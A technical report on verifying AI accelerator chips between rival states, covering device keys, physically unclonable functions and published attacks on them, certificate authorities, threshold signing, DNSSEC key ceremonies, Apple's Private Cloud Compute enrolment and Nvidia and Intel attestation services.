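Nvidia helped to found Caliptra in 2022, but its external root-of-trust chips accept only Nvidia's own attestation certificates. Its BlueField-3 and ConnectX-9 networking products let customers add their own certificate chains alongside Nvidia's. A customer's certificate would change who vouches for the device, but anyone with a copy of the old private key could still use it unless the device also generated a new one.

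CHIPS Alliance (2026) previewed a specification for a common method of installing such identities, to be presented at an October conference. Under the specification, a device generates a new key pair and requests a certificate for it. The request is bound to the device's existing identity and its measurements. Caliptra's developers expect to adopt the specification. But because the request relies on the existing identity, someone who had stolen the factory key could forge a request, and owners would still need to verify which chip they were communicating with.

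Baker and colleagues list problems that on-chip verification has yet to solve, including developing "highly vetted, open-source" security hardware and getting it adopted in leading AI chips. They add that states may need to replace insecure chips already in use.

### A key that two states create together

Two rival states could each contribute a secret to a chip's key, so that neither could calculate the key alone. But if they fed both secrets into Caliptra as field entropy, neither state could tell from the resulting public key whether the chip had used its secret, because Caliptra passes its inputs through a one-way function.

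A different kind of arithmetic makes that check possible. Dauterman and colleagues used it in *True2F* (2019), a design for login tokens that doesn't require users to trust the manufacturer. In the simplified version below, each public number is the remainder when 2 to the power of the private number is divided by 101.

| Contributor | Private number | Public number |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 37 | 55 |
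| Inspecting state | 52 | 97 |
| Operating state | 81 | 67 |
| **Joint key** | **70** | **6** |

The joint private key is the sum of the three private numbers, 170, keeping the last two digits. The ceremony might run as follows, with both states' engineers in the room:

1. The chip and the two states each choose a private number, calculate the public number and announce a hash of it.
2. After all three hashes are out, everyone reveals their public numbers and checks them against the hashes.
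3. Each state sends its private number to the chip through a cable from its own equipment, so that the other state can't see it.
4. The chip adds the three private numbers and announces the joint public key, 6.
5. Each state multiplies the public numbers: 55 × 97 × 67 = 357,445, which leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 101. The result matches, so both states sign a certificate for the key.

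The hashes in step 1 stop anyone from choosing a public number after seeing the others. Without them, a dishonest chip could wait until it saw 97 and 67, then announce 61 as its own. The product of the three numbers would leave a remainder of 14, which is the public key for the private key 10. If the chipmaker had picked 10 in advance, it would know the joint private key, and both states' checks would still pass.

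Suppose the operating state has obtained the chip's private number from a cooperative chipmaker. It knows the chip's 37 and its own 81, but it still needs the inspecting state's 52. In the toy version, it could try all hundred possibilities. A real ceremony would do the same sums with elliptic curves and numbers of about 256 bits, which would leave too many possibilities for an ordinary computer to search.

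The ceremony makes any earlier copy of the factory secret useless, but the finished key is stored in a circuit that one side may have designed. That circuit could save the joint private key and reveal it to the operating state later, or leak it through its signatures. Common signature schemes use a new random number for each signature, and a rigged chip could choose those numbers so that an accomplice could work out the private key from signatures that look normal to everyone else. *True2F* counters this kind of leak by having the user's computer contribute to the random number and check the result. In a treaty, the inspecting state's equipment would have to do this for every signature.

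The states would still have to trust that the chip measures its firmware correctly and that nobody has since opened the package to extract the key.

Creating keys this way would take a lot of work. At five minutes per chip, 100,000 chips would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly ten weeks for 20 stations running eight hours each working day. The chips would also have to support the procedure, and Nvidia has published no way to replace the device key in an H100's fuses.

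## Physically unclonable functions as a source of identity

Two chips made from the same design are never exactly alike. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns the small differences between them into a number specific to one chip. The chip can measure that number again whenever it needs its device key, so it doesn't have to store the key in fuses while the power is off.

An attacker with a laboratory can try to extract keys stored in fuses. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* shows that a focused ion beam can expose bits held in antifuses, a type of write-once memory, in an ordinary microcontroller. If the key comes from a physically unclonable function (PUF) instead, an unpowered chip contains no stored key to read.

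### Memory cells and racing signals

The most common design uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory built into nearly every digital chip. An SRAM cell holds one bit in a loop of two inverters, each of which drives the other towards the opposite value. Designers try to make the inverters equally strong, but tiny differences between the transistors leave one slightly stronger, so the cell usually settles at the same value each time the power comes on. A few thousand cells give a pattern of 0s and 1s that the chip can repeat and other chips don't share. The mismatch does not appear in the chip's layout, as *Public-Key Based Authentication Architecture for IoT Devices Using PUF* (2020) points out, so a thief with the design files can't work out the pattern.

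Some cells are so nearly balanced that they can settle to either 0 or 1. Temperature, supply voltage and ageing also flip bits, according to *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026). *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to write 1 into every cell, cut the power briefly, and use only the cells that come back as 0, because those are strongly biased toward 0.

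An arbiter PUF instead compares the speed of two electrical signals travelling through a row of stages. At each stage, one bit of an input called the challenge determines whether the signals go straight on or swap paths. A latch at the end, called the arbiter, outputs a response of 0 or 1, depending on which signal arrives first. A 64-stage arbiter PUF accepts 2⁶⁴ challenges, and each chip has its own set of responses.

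*Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke et al., 2010) calls the SRAM type a weak PUF and the arbiter type a strong PUF. "Weak" means that the PUF has very few challenges, often just one, rather than that it is insecure. The chip keeps a weak PUF's response inside and uses it as a secret key. A strong PUF has too many challenges for anyone to record them all, and someone who knows some of the responses should be unable to predict the rest.

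With a strong PUF, an inspector could record 10,000 challenges and responses while holding the chip, then later send a few of those challenges and compare the responses to check that it is the same chip. This requires no key, but it proves nothing about the chip's firmware. Attestation requires a key to sign measurements, and a weak PUF can supply that key.

### From a noisy reading to an exact key

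A device key with a single wrong bit is useless, so a chip can't use the raw start-up pattern as its key. A fuzzy extractor corrects the errors. It works in two phases. Enrolment happens once, usually in the factory, and reconstruction happens each time the chip needs the key. In the example below, five memory cells protect one bit of the key.

| Phase | Step | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Read the five cells | 10110 |
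| | Write the key bit, 1, five times | 11111 |
| | Mark with a 1 each place where the two rows differ | 01001 |
| Reconstruction | Read the cells again; one has changed | 10**0**10 |
| | Flip the bits in the marked places | 11011 |
| | Take the majority | 1 |

The marks, 01001, are the helper data. The chip can store them without keeping them secret, because a key bit of 0 and a first reading of 01001 would have produced the same marks. An outsider who sees them learns that the cells read either 10110 or 01001, but not which. The two readings are equally likely only if each cell is equally likely to start at 0 or 1. If 60% of cells started at 1, the outsider could guess this key bit correctly 60% of the time.

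Suppose each cell has a 5% chance of differing from its enrolled value. The majority is wrong when at least three of the five cells have changed, which has probability

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

or about 0.12%. But a 256-bit key needs 256 correct majorities in a row, and the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − 0.00116)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.26

The chip would lose its identity at about one start in four. Using 15 cells per bit would reduce that to about one start in 21,000, but would require 3,840 cells. Stronger codes fail less often and use fewer cells. For example, a designer could keep the five-fold repetition and add a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, that repairs up to five wrong bits in every block of 255. Two such blocks have more than enough room for the key, use 2,550 cells, and fail about once in 700,000 starts.

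In this scheme, someone has to choose the key bits at enrolment, which brings back the risks of injected and chip-generated keys. Some designs avoid the choice by deriving the key from the cells' own pattern.

### Software copies of strong PUFs

An arbiter PUF has an enormous number of challenges but a simple structure. Each stage adds a small lead to one signal or the other, and the arbiter reports only who is ahead at the end. In the usual model, the final lead is

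Δ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + w₆₅Φ₆₅

The values Φ are each +1 or −1, and anyone can calculate them from the challenge. The weights w come from the chip's delays. An attacker who estimates the 65 weights can therefore predict the response to each of the 2⁶⁴ challenges.

Rührmair and colleagues estimated them with logistic regression, a basic machine-learning method, on a desktop computer that cost less than €1,000. They also attacked XOR arbiter PUFs, which feed one challenge to several arbiter PUFs and output 1 if an odd number of them output 1. Every model in the table was of a 64-stage PUF and reached 99% accuracy.

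| Arbiter PUFs combined | Challenge–response pairs | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds |
| 4 | 12,000 | 3 minutes 42 seconds |
| 5 | 80,000 | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 6 | 200,000 | 31 hours |

The data came from simulated circuits. Real circuits are noisier, but when the researchers corrupted some of the training responses, the attack still worked given three to four times as much data. A real 64-stage arbiter PUF repeats only about 95% of its responses when temperature and voltage vary, so a model that is 99% accurate can pass for the chip.

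Designers have not so far stayed ahead of modelling attacks by combining more arbiters, despite the steep rise in training time. Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues (2019), in *Splitting the Interpose PUF*, modelled a newer arbiter-based design in times ranging from seconds to days. Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack*, then modelled the arbiters inside an XOR PUF one at a time. They send a challenge, followed by 16 slightly altered versions of it. If the response often changes, one of the races was probably close, and a program can use this information to work out a single arbiter's weights.

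The attack was tested on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can configure. For a PUF with nine arbiters, collecting the data took about 57 hours, and each training run took two or three minutes. The models predicted the individual arbiters with about 96% accuracy. Nine such models with independent errors would get the combined response right only about 75% of the time, so an inspector who asked for a few hundred responses would notice the errors. Still, an attacker with good estimates of all nine arbiters has finished the difficult part of the attack and could use more data to refine them.

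A state operating the chips would have them for years, far longer than 57 hours. A hash circuit around the PUF can prevent outsiders from choosing challenges or seeing raw responses, but it doesn't stop someone who can measure inside the chip. Tajik, Dietz and colleagues (2015) fully characterised arbiter PUFs, including XOR versions, from the faint light their transistors emit (*Photonic Side Channel Analysis of Arbiter PUFs*).

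### Reading and copying an SRAM PUF

Machine learning is little use against an SRAM PUF because each cell is largely independent of its neighbours, so an attacker has to read the cells. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues read them and then made what they believed was the first physical clone of a PUF. They used a focused ion beam to edit the circuit of a second chip so that its memory started up in the same pattern as the original's. Slides from the same Berlin group, *Invasive PUF Analysis* (2013), show that they worked from the back of the chip and disconnected selected transistors, which biased the cells but left the memory fully functional.

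PUF vendors often promise that tampering will change the response and so destroy the key. In a later review, *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier and colleagues report that an attacker can remove as much as 99% of a chip's thickness without affecting an SRAM PUF. They attribute this to a conflict between reliability and tamper sensitivity, because manufacturers want a pattern that survives heat, cold and age, and such a pattern tends to survive tampering too.

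A dishonest state operating the chip could forge attestations without a physical clone. Once it had the start-up pattern and the public helper data, it could compute the device key on a laptop. The hard part is reading the pattern from an advanced chip. The Berlin group worked on microcontrollers, at least one made with a 180-nanometre process, and the memory cells in a current AI chip are far smaller.

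*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) is more optimistic about PUFs because it considers characterising one infeasible at present, though it expects measuring techniques may improve. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the Berlin group only had to read the 0s and 1s that the PUF's transistors produced. Reconstructing a PUF from the physical properties of its transistors may well be infeasible.

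Recent attacks target secrets while a running chip holds them in ordinary circuits. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) lowered an FPGA's supply voltage so quickly that its internal clock stopped while its circuits kept their contents. They then recovered secret bits with a laser and, separately, by measuring the chip's impedance. They tested AMD FPGAs, but Microchip acknowledged that its PolarFire SoC was also affected.

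The PolarFire SoC derives its keys from a PUF. In its advisory *PSIRT-118* (2025), Microchip says the chance of extracting the keys that protect the chip's configuration is extremely low, partly because customers usually program the chip "in a trusted location". Under a treaty, that location would belong to the party under suspicion. Microchip advises customers to add a circuit that detects a stopped clock and erases the data. A further clock-freezing attack, *Chypothermia* (2026), went to AMD and Microchip for review in June 2026.

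### What a PUF changes for a distrustful state

A PUF helps most against attackers who try to steal a chip's key after production. Someone who breaks into the factory's records a year later may find no keys there, and someone who steals an unpowered chip will find no key in its fuses.

A physically unclonable function offers less protection against a dishonest factory. During enrolment, the chip has to read its cells and produce helper data, and test equipment with access to the raw reading could save a copy. That copy would be as useful, and as hard to detect, as a copy of an injected key.

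A dishonest chip designer could leave out the PUF. Like a rigged random number generator, the readout circuit could encrypt a predictable input, such as the chip's serial number, and present the result as the start-up pattern. It could also flip 5% of the bits at random on each reading to imitate a real PUF's noise. The designer could fake a strong PUF in the same way, with a circuit that encrypts each challenge, so an inspector who recorded 10,000 responses in person would gain no protection against this.

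Even a readout circuit that works correctly might report a planted pattern. *UnTrustZone* describes how an attacker can speed up the ageing of SRAM so that the data it holds leaves an imprint on its later start-up state. The attacker uses this to recover secrets, but a factory might be able to use the same effect to push cells towards values it chose.

To rule out these tricks, the inspecting state would have to examine the circuit itself. The word "unclonable" describes the natural variation between transistors, but a remote verifier receives only the numbers that a circuit outputs.

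### Fingerprints that an inspector can read directly

Some physical fingerprints need no circuit on the chip. An optical PUF is a small transparent token full of scattered particles. A laser shone through it produces a speckle pattern that depends on the position of every particle and the angle of the beam. Surfaces can also serve as fingerprints. A microscope can show the roughness of a chip's package, which is different on every unit, and a dab of clear glue mixed with reflective flakes makes a fingerprint that an ordinary camera can record.

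The inspecting state can enrol these fingerprints itself and read them with its own instrument, so the chipmaker has no readout circuit to rig. Nothing has to stay secret either, and the operating state may know exactly what the surface looks like, provided that it can't manufacture another with the same detail.

The inspector has to be there when the picture is taken, because the operating state could otherwise send an old one. Visits are expensive, but the inspector can check a random sample instead of every chip. If the operating state had swapped 1% of 100,000 chips, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a running server, however, a heat sink or cold plate usually covers the chip, so the operator might have to shut the machine down for each check. Heat and handling also wear the surface, so the inspector has to decide how much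 change to accept without letting a good forgery through.

The operating state will suspect that the inspector's camera records more than surfaces and will want to take it apart before it is used, which gives the state a chance to tamper with it. The inspector could bring several identical cameras, let the state pick some to dismantle, and put the rest straight into use.

A matching surface identifies the package but not the circuits underneath. The operating state might move a genuine lid onto a different chip, so the fingerprint would have to extend across a joint that breaks when someone removes the lid. The fingerprint also has to be tied to a key. At registration, the inspector could photograph the package and record the chip's public key. On later visits, the inspector could check both, testing the key by sending a fresh nonce through a cable connected directly to the chip. That would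 catch an operator who had swapped the chip, but not one who had copied the key and was answering remote requests from a laptop between visits, because the real chip would still be in place and would sign correctly.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, gives physical checks a similarly limited role. Under its proposal, inspectors would check random samples of the verification equipment to establish who made each device. PUFs and seals would be a helpful layer but never the only one. The paper classes any information-processing chip that a state did not make domestically as "always untrusted, even if inspected".

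## Who signs the certificate that vouches for a chip

NVIDIA runs the certificate system for its own devices, so an inspector has only the company's word that a given key belongs to a genuine chip. Whoever holds a certificate authority's signing key can sign false statements that no check on the chip would expose.

One way the authority can lie is by signing a certificate that identifies a key made on a laptop as an AI chip's key. Software on the laptop can then imitate the chip and forge attestations, as it could with a copied device key, but without anyone needing a chip or a stolen key.

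An authority can also give one chip two identities. Suppose an operating state owns 1,000 chips and wants to hide 500 of them. If the chipmaker gives each of the other 500 a second key and certificate, those 500 can answer attestation requests as if they were 1,000 chips.

The authority can also refuse to certify a chip. An uncertified chip computes as well as a certified one, but it can't prove what it is. Apple already has this power over its own products, because they get their attestation certificates from Apple's servers, which can reject a request. Under a treaty that treated uncertified chips as violations, the authority could put a rival's new data centre out of use by refusing to certify its chips or by revoking their certificates later.

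| What the authority does | Trace it leaves | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies a software imitation | A certificate that looks like any other | An inspector who visits and finds no chip |
| Gives one chip two identities | Two valid certificates with different keys | An inspector who tests both supposed chips by cable |
| Refuses to certify a genuine chip | A missing certificate | The owner, at once |

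If the authority refuses to certify a chip, the owner notices immediately but may not learn why, since the authority can always cite a technical fault. A false certificate is much harder to spot, but once someone finds one, the signature proves that either the authority or someone who stole its key signed it.

### Governments and signing keys

Every certificate authority is subject to the laws of the state where it operates. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to give the FBI a signed software file that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court decided whether the law allowed such an order. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work.

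Governments can also control who gets chips. In April 2025 the United States told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. There seems to be no public case of a government making a chipmaker issue a false device certificate or withhold a genuine one. But an inspecting state would have to plan for both, because governments already use their powers to demand signatures and block sales.

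An honest authority can also lose control of its key. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates for websites. Someone used one for Google's sites against about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Google's browser exposed the fraud because it carried its own list of the keys Google used. DigiNotar's records were less helpful because they contained serial numbers that investigators could not match to any known certificate.

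### China's replacement for a foreign root

A state that distrusts a foreign root can build its own. China did so with the trusted cryptography module (TCM), a counterpart to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) specified by the Trusted Computing Group that uses Chinese algorithms. A Chinese standard, as translated by Code of China, names the TCM's endorsement key, the long-lived key that identifies the module, as the root of trust for reporting.

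The law favoured the domestic module. According to ICMC's *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), a set of conference slides, only products certified by the state cryptography regulator could be sold or used in China, and the rule covered TPM chips. The regulator's current interface standard for the module, the National Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing* (2020), took effect in July 2021.

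Server makers had to adapt. Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM* says that a server system in China does not support the TPM but accepts a TCM on an adapter card. The manual for another Lenovo server rules out only the built-in TPM and lets customers in mainland China fit either a TPM or a TCM adapter. China has since gone beyond replacing the module. *Trusted Platform Control Module*, from the documentation for the Chinese operating system openEuler, describes an architecture called Trusted Computing 3.0. It rests on "self-controlled" cryptography and control chips, and it actively controls the whole machine.

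This gives China a root that no foreign company can withhold or misuse. It does not help with mutual inspection, because it only changes which side has to doubt the root. An agreement between two rival states requires certificates that both can accept.

### Each state signs the chips it has examined

The simplest arrangement leaves the chipmaker's certificate in place and adds others. Engineers from the inspecting state examine a chip, test its key over a cable and sign a certificate for its public key. The operating state can do the same. Each state's verifier accepts only chips with a certificate signed by that state. This is similar to an owner endorsing a chip's identity, except that the endorser is a rival.

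Cross-signing makes a chipmaker's false certificate useless by itself, since the inspectors would never have examined a laptop in another country. It also weakens the chipmaker's power to refuse, because the states can agree to accept their own signatures without the chipmaker's.

However, the new signature is only as reliable as the examination, which can't rule out that someone has copied the key. Engineers can cut some chips open, but that destroys them, so they would have to decide whether to sign the rest of the batch based on what they found in the destroyed chips.

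The states would be unwise to save time by cross-signing the chipmaker's certificate authority instead of signing for individual chips. Web authorities often sign one another's keys this way, but a state that did so would vouch for every certificate the chipmaker later issued, including false ones.

### A public log of certificates

After DigiNotar, browser makers turned to Certificate Transparency, under which authorities submit website certificates to append-only public logs. The main browsers reject certificates that lack proof of submission. In September 2015, Google learned from one of these logs that a Symantec authority had created a google.com certificate that Google had never requested.

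A log hashes its certificates in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. Removing or changing any certificate would change that top hash. To prove that one certificate is among 100,000, the log supplies only about 17 hashes, which a verifier can use to recompute the top one. A dishonest log operator might show different lists to different people, but two states could detect this by comparing top hashes every day.

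A log of chip certificates would lack the web's best way of detecting a false certificate, which is for the rightful owner to notice it. Google recognised its own name on a certificate it had not ordered, but a software imitation of a chip has no rightful owner to complain. The states could still compare the number of certificates in the log with the number of chips declared. If an operating state had declared 100,000 chips and the log showed 100,400 certificates for it, the extra 400 would need an explanation.

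Counting would not catch a state that declared 400 laptops as chips and ran 400 real chips without certificates, because the totals would match. To catch that, inspectors would need the foundry's production figures or a visit to the data centre. A log would reveal that one chip had two identities only if each entry included something the inspectors had measured themselves, such as a fingerprint of the package, because a dishonest authority could invent a second serial number.

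### Splitting the signing key

In threshold signing, n parties each hold a share of one signing key, and any k of them can sign together without ever assembling the key. Suppose two rival states and a neutral third state each hold a share, and signing requires any two of them. In this toy version, the key is 42, and the shares lie on a straight line that starts at 42 and rises by 17 at each step. The certificate's hash is 5.

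| Party | Share | Partial signature: share × 5, keeping the remainder after division by 101 |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 59 | 93 |
| State B | 76 | 77 |
| Neutral state | 93 | 61 |

States A and B combine their partial signatures as 2 × 93 − 77 = 109, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 101. Signing with the whole key gives the same result, since 42 × 5 = 210 also leaves 8. State B and the neutral state can produce the same signature, with 3 × 77 − 2 × 61 = 109. Two points determine a straight line, but a line through only one known point could have any starting value, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

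In this example, anyone could work backwards from 8 to 42, but real schemes prevent this. They also avoid having one person draw the line, because that person would know the key. Instead, each party draws its own line and gives every other party one point on it, and each party then adds up the points it receives.

If a certificate needs signatures from k of n signers, k dishonest signers can certify a fake chip, and n − k + 1 signers can block a genuine one by refusing to sign.

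| Arrangement | Signers needed to certify a false chip | Refusals needed to block a genuine chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker alone | 1 | 1 |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |

Under 2-of-2, neither rival can certify a laptop without the other, but either can hold up 10,000 new chips during an unrelated quarrel, and if either loses its share, nobody can sign at all. Adding the neutral state removes the veto but also some of the protection, because state A and the neutral state could now certify a laptop against state B's wishes. The two columns always add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of signers, making forgery harder makes obstruction easier.

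State B might not find out, because a typical threshold signature doesn't show which shares produced it. Requiring any two separate signatures instead would offer the same protection and show who signed. The certificates would be a little longer, which seems a minor drawback. If every certificate also had to appear in a public log, state B would at least see the ones it had not approved.

Splitting the signing key among several parties does not guarantee that the certificate is true. If three honest signers all relied on the same false message from a factory, they would certify the same counterfeit chip.

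### An international body and the internet's root key

States could instead give the signing key to an international body and watch it being used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that new security hardware could make chip oversight, now largely American, more multilateral. DNSSEC, the system that adds signatures to the internet's domain names, offers a precedent for sharing a root key. It depends on a single root key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates those names, operates the key.

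According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, PTI usually uses the key four times a year, each time to sign the working keys for a three-month period. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles:

1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers open the safes that hold the hardware security modules and the credentials for activating them.
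3. Three of seven "crypto officers" use their own metal keys to open the deposit boxes that contain the credentials.
4. Staff insert the credentials, and the module signs.

PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organisations unconnected with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, which manages the working keys. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups requires five of seven people who are independent in the same way. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the outside keyholders describes checking seals, serial numbers and tamper-evident bags while ICANN staff follow a script on a public video stream. The keyholders never handle the key, and nobody in the room can see what happens inside the module.

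PTI puts the chance of finding enough colluders below one in a million, assuming that 5% of its trusted people are dishonest. With one administrator, one internal witness, two pairs of safe controllers and seven officers, the chance is about one in 11 million if 5% are dishonest, but about one in 1,300 if 20% are. The calculation also assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's, but an intelligence service can choose whom to approach and can approach them all.

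Both sites are in the United States. The keyholder who wrote for APNIC warns that government action could keep foreign officers out, and suggests adding sites elsewhere, for example near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. A host government might also be able to seize the site and drill open the boxes, since the credentials stay in the building. PTI's published policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every officer's smartcard. The foreign officers would probably know something was wrong, but they could not prevent it. Rival states would do better to have each officer take the credential home.

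Ceremonies also depend on people being able to travel. ICANN recalls that the pandemic forced the outside participants to attend remotely for a time. Replacing the root key is also slow. ICANN published the new key in January 2025 and switched to it on 11 October 2026. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, the switch went to plan despite reports of some affected systems, and ICANN is due to revoke the old key in January 2027.

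The precedent fits chips imperfectly. PTI signs a few keys each quarter, and anyone can read the list of domains they protect. A treaty body would have to certify perhaps 100,000 chips, and a video stream of the signing would not show whether each key belonged to a real chip.

### How Apple enrols its AI servers

Apple has built a commercial system that joins the signing to a check of the hardware. Its Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the enrolment:

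1. At the factory, Apple lists a server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
2. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again, comparing data from independent sources.
3. An observer from outside the company monitors this process.
4. Apple issues a certificate for keys that depend on a secret in the server's own chip.
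5. Customers' devices refuse to send data to any server whose certificate they can't validate.

Apple also commissioned the accounting firm EY to examine these controls independently. EY's *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) says that one ceremony may cover thousands of servers, so a software toolkit runs the checks, and each server must pass five. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part, the signing modules stay offline, and the toolkit confirms that the modules have issued no certificates outside the ceremonies. An examiner can have the toolkit list the queries behind a check and repeat them by hand, a feature that rival inspectors would want.

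EY concluded that the controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. It did not test the physical security of three companies whose data centres Apple uses, and it said such controls may miss, for example, flaws in a manufacturer's design.

Apple designed the process to detect tampering with its supply chain, so all three teams in the quorum can be Apple's own. In addition to having a representative present, a rival state would need its own imaging equipment and a share of the signing key, so that it could block any certificate it objected to.

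In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which run on hardware Apple doesn't make. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the software attestation must rest on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) confirms that the machines combine Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For a separate Google service, InfoQ (2026) reports that the certificate company DigiCert provides attestation independent of Google's own.

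A thief who breached one of these vendors would still have to breach another. But they are all American, so the US government might be able to compel them all. Two rival states could adapt the rule by requiring every server to carry both a TPM and a TCM, each from a maker that one side trusts. Forging a report on the server's start-up software would then require subverting both modules or the code that feeds them measurements. Neither module can inspect the GPU, because only the GPU's own root of trust can measure its firmware.

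## Checking attestations through the chipmaker's service or on one's own machines

After a chip signs its report, a verifier has to accept or reject it. Customers can use Nvidia's cloud service as the verifier, send the report to another company, or run verifier software on their own machines. The choice affects who learns about the chips and who can stop the checking, but Nvidia always supplies the data that the verifier compares the report with.

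### Nvidia's remote service

As well as the services that supply reference values and revocation status, NVIDIA runs a Remote Attestation Service, which judges reports itself. A check works like this:

1. The party that wants the answer chooses a nonce.
2. Software on the machine with the GPU passes the nonce to the GPU and collects its signed report and certificates.
3. The software sends these over the internet to Nvidia.
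4. Nvidia's service acts as the verifier and checks them.
5. The service returns a token, a short file with the result and Nvidia's signature.
6. The party that asked checks the signature and decides what to do.

A sample token that Intel published shows how little is left to judge in step 6. It gives the GPU's model and firmware versions, repeats the nonce, and records that secure boot was on, debugging was off and the measurements matched, but it does not list the measurements.

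An inspecting state that received only the token would have Nvidia's verdict but could not repeat the comparison. Nvidia could approve forbidden firmware or sign a token for a GPU that did not exist. The state could guard against the first deception by also asking for the GPU's original report and checking it on its own computer, but only if the reference values had not been falsified.

If someone cuts the connection, no new tokens arrive. The GPUs can still compute, but any software that waits for a token before sending them data will stop.

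Nvidia says it runs the service inside an attested enclave, a trusted execution environment in the cloud. This could reassure an outsider if Nvidia published the service's code and let anyone check the enclave's attestation. The outsider would then rely on whoever made the enclave's processor.

### Nvidia's reasons and its privacy notice

Nvidia recommends this arrangement over the others, promising "the highest level of security and operational simplicity" in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Elsewhere, the company says customers don't have to build their own verification system, other software can read the tokens because they follow an industry standard, and the service can handle thousands of GPUs.

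These are mostly reasons of convenience, but the security claim also makes sense for an ordinary customer, because Nvidia's service can learn of a revocation at once and an intruder on the customer's machine can't alter the service's code. However, the arrangement labelled "most secure" also gives the chipmaker the most control, which is a problem for a state that suspects the chipmaker.

According to the service's privacy notice, Nvidia collects IP addresses and information about the GPU, including its unique identity and certificates. It uses this data to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting. Nvidia says it will delete the data when it no longer needs it for those purposes, but sets no time limit.

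If a data centre used Nvidia's service to check each of its 10,000 GPUs every morning, Nvidia would have a list of all 10,000 after one day. It could compare the list with its sales records to find the original buyers, and the IP addresses would suggest where the GPUs were. After a few months, Nvidia could also see when the site had expanded and which GPUs had stopped reporting. The operator could hide its IP address by sending the requests through another country, but it could not hide the GPUs' identities, because the service needs their certificates to verify the attestations.

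### Asking Intel for a second opinion

Intel runs its own verification service, Intel Trust Authority. A customer whose GPU works alongside an Intel processor can have both checked in one request:

1. Intel's client software collects evidence from the processor and from the GPU, and sends both to Intel.
2. Intel checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's remote service.
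3. Nvidia returns a token, and Intel checks the certificate behind it.
4. Intel includes Nvidia's results in a token of its own.

For the GPU, Intel's token shows only that Nvidia approved it. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel returns an error instead of a token, and a long delay may cause the nonce to expire.

Intel also strongly recommends that customers supply an Nvidia access key, because Nvidia may otherwise slow or interrupt their service. Nvidia can probably use the key to identify the customer, even though the request comes from Intel. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, so checking 100,000 GPUs would take at least 12,500 requests.

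Adding Intel means an inspecting state must trust Intel as well as Nvidia. Nvidia can still approve a false report, and either company can withhold the result. When a customer asks about a GPU alone, Intel copies Nvidia's claims into a token it signs, so a dishonest Intel could change them. A second verifier would help only if both companies examined the original report separately and the state required them to agree.

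Intel offers an option in which its service runs a local copy of the GPU verifier instead of sending each report to Nvidia. But that copy still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

### Running the verifier locally

A customer can also run a verifier on its own machine. The software collects the report in the same way but checks it without sending it to anyone. Under a treaty, the operating state could send its reports to the inspecting state, which could check them in its own capital with a verifier that its engineers had read or written.

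Nvidia could no longer lie about the result of the comparison, but it would still supply what goes into it:

| What the verifier needs | How Nvidia could abuse it | What a state could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | Certify a key that belongs to no GPU | A list of keys from GPUs that its engineers have examined |
| Reference values | Approve firmware with a hidden function | Measurements taken from GPUs running firmware that both states have approved |
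| Revocation status | Vouch for a stolen key, or reject a genuine GPU | Its own list of keys to reject |

The verifier needs to get the root certificate only once, but it normally requests certificate statuses and reference values over the internet, and these requests can also reveal information. A status request identifies a certificate by its serial number, so if the verifier asks about a GPU's own certificate, Nvidia can tell which GPU the customer is checking. A request for reference values shows which firmware version the GPU runs.

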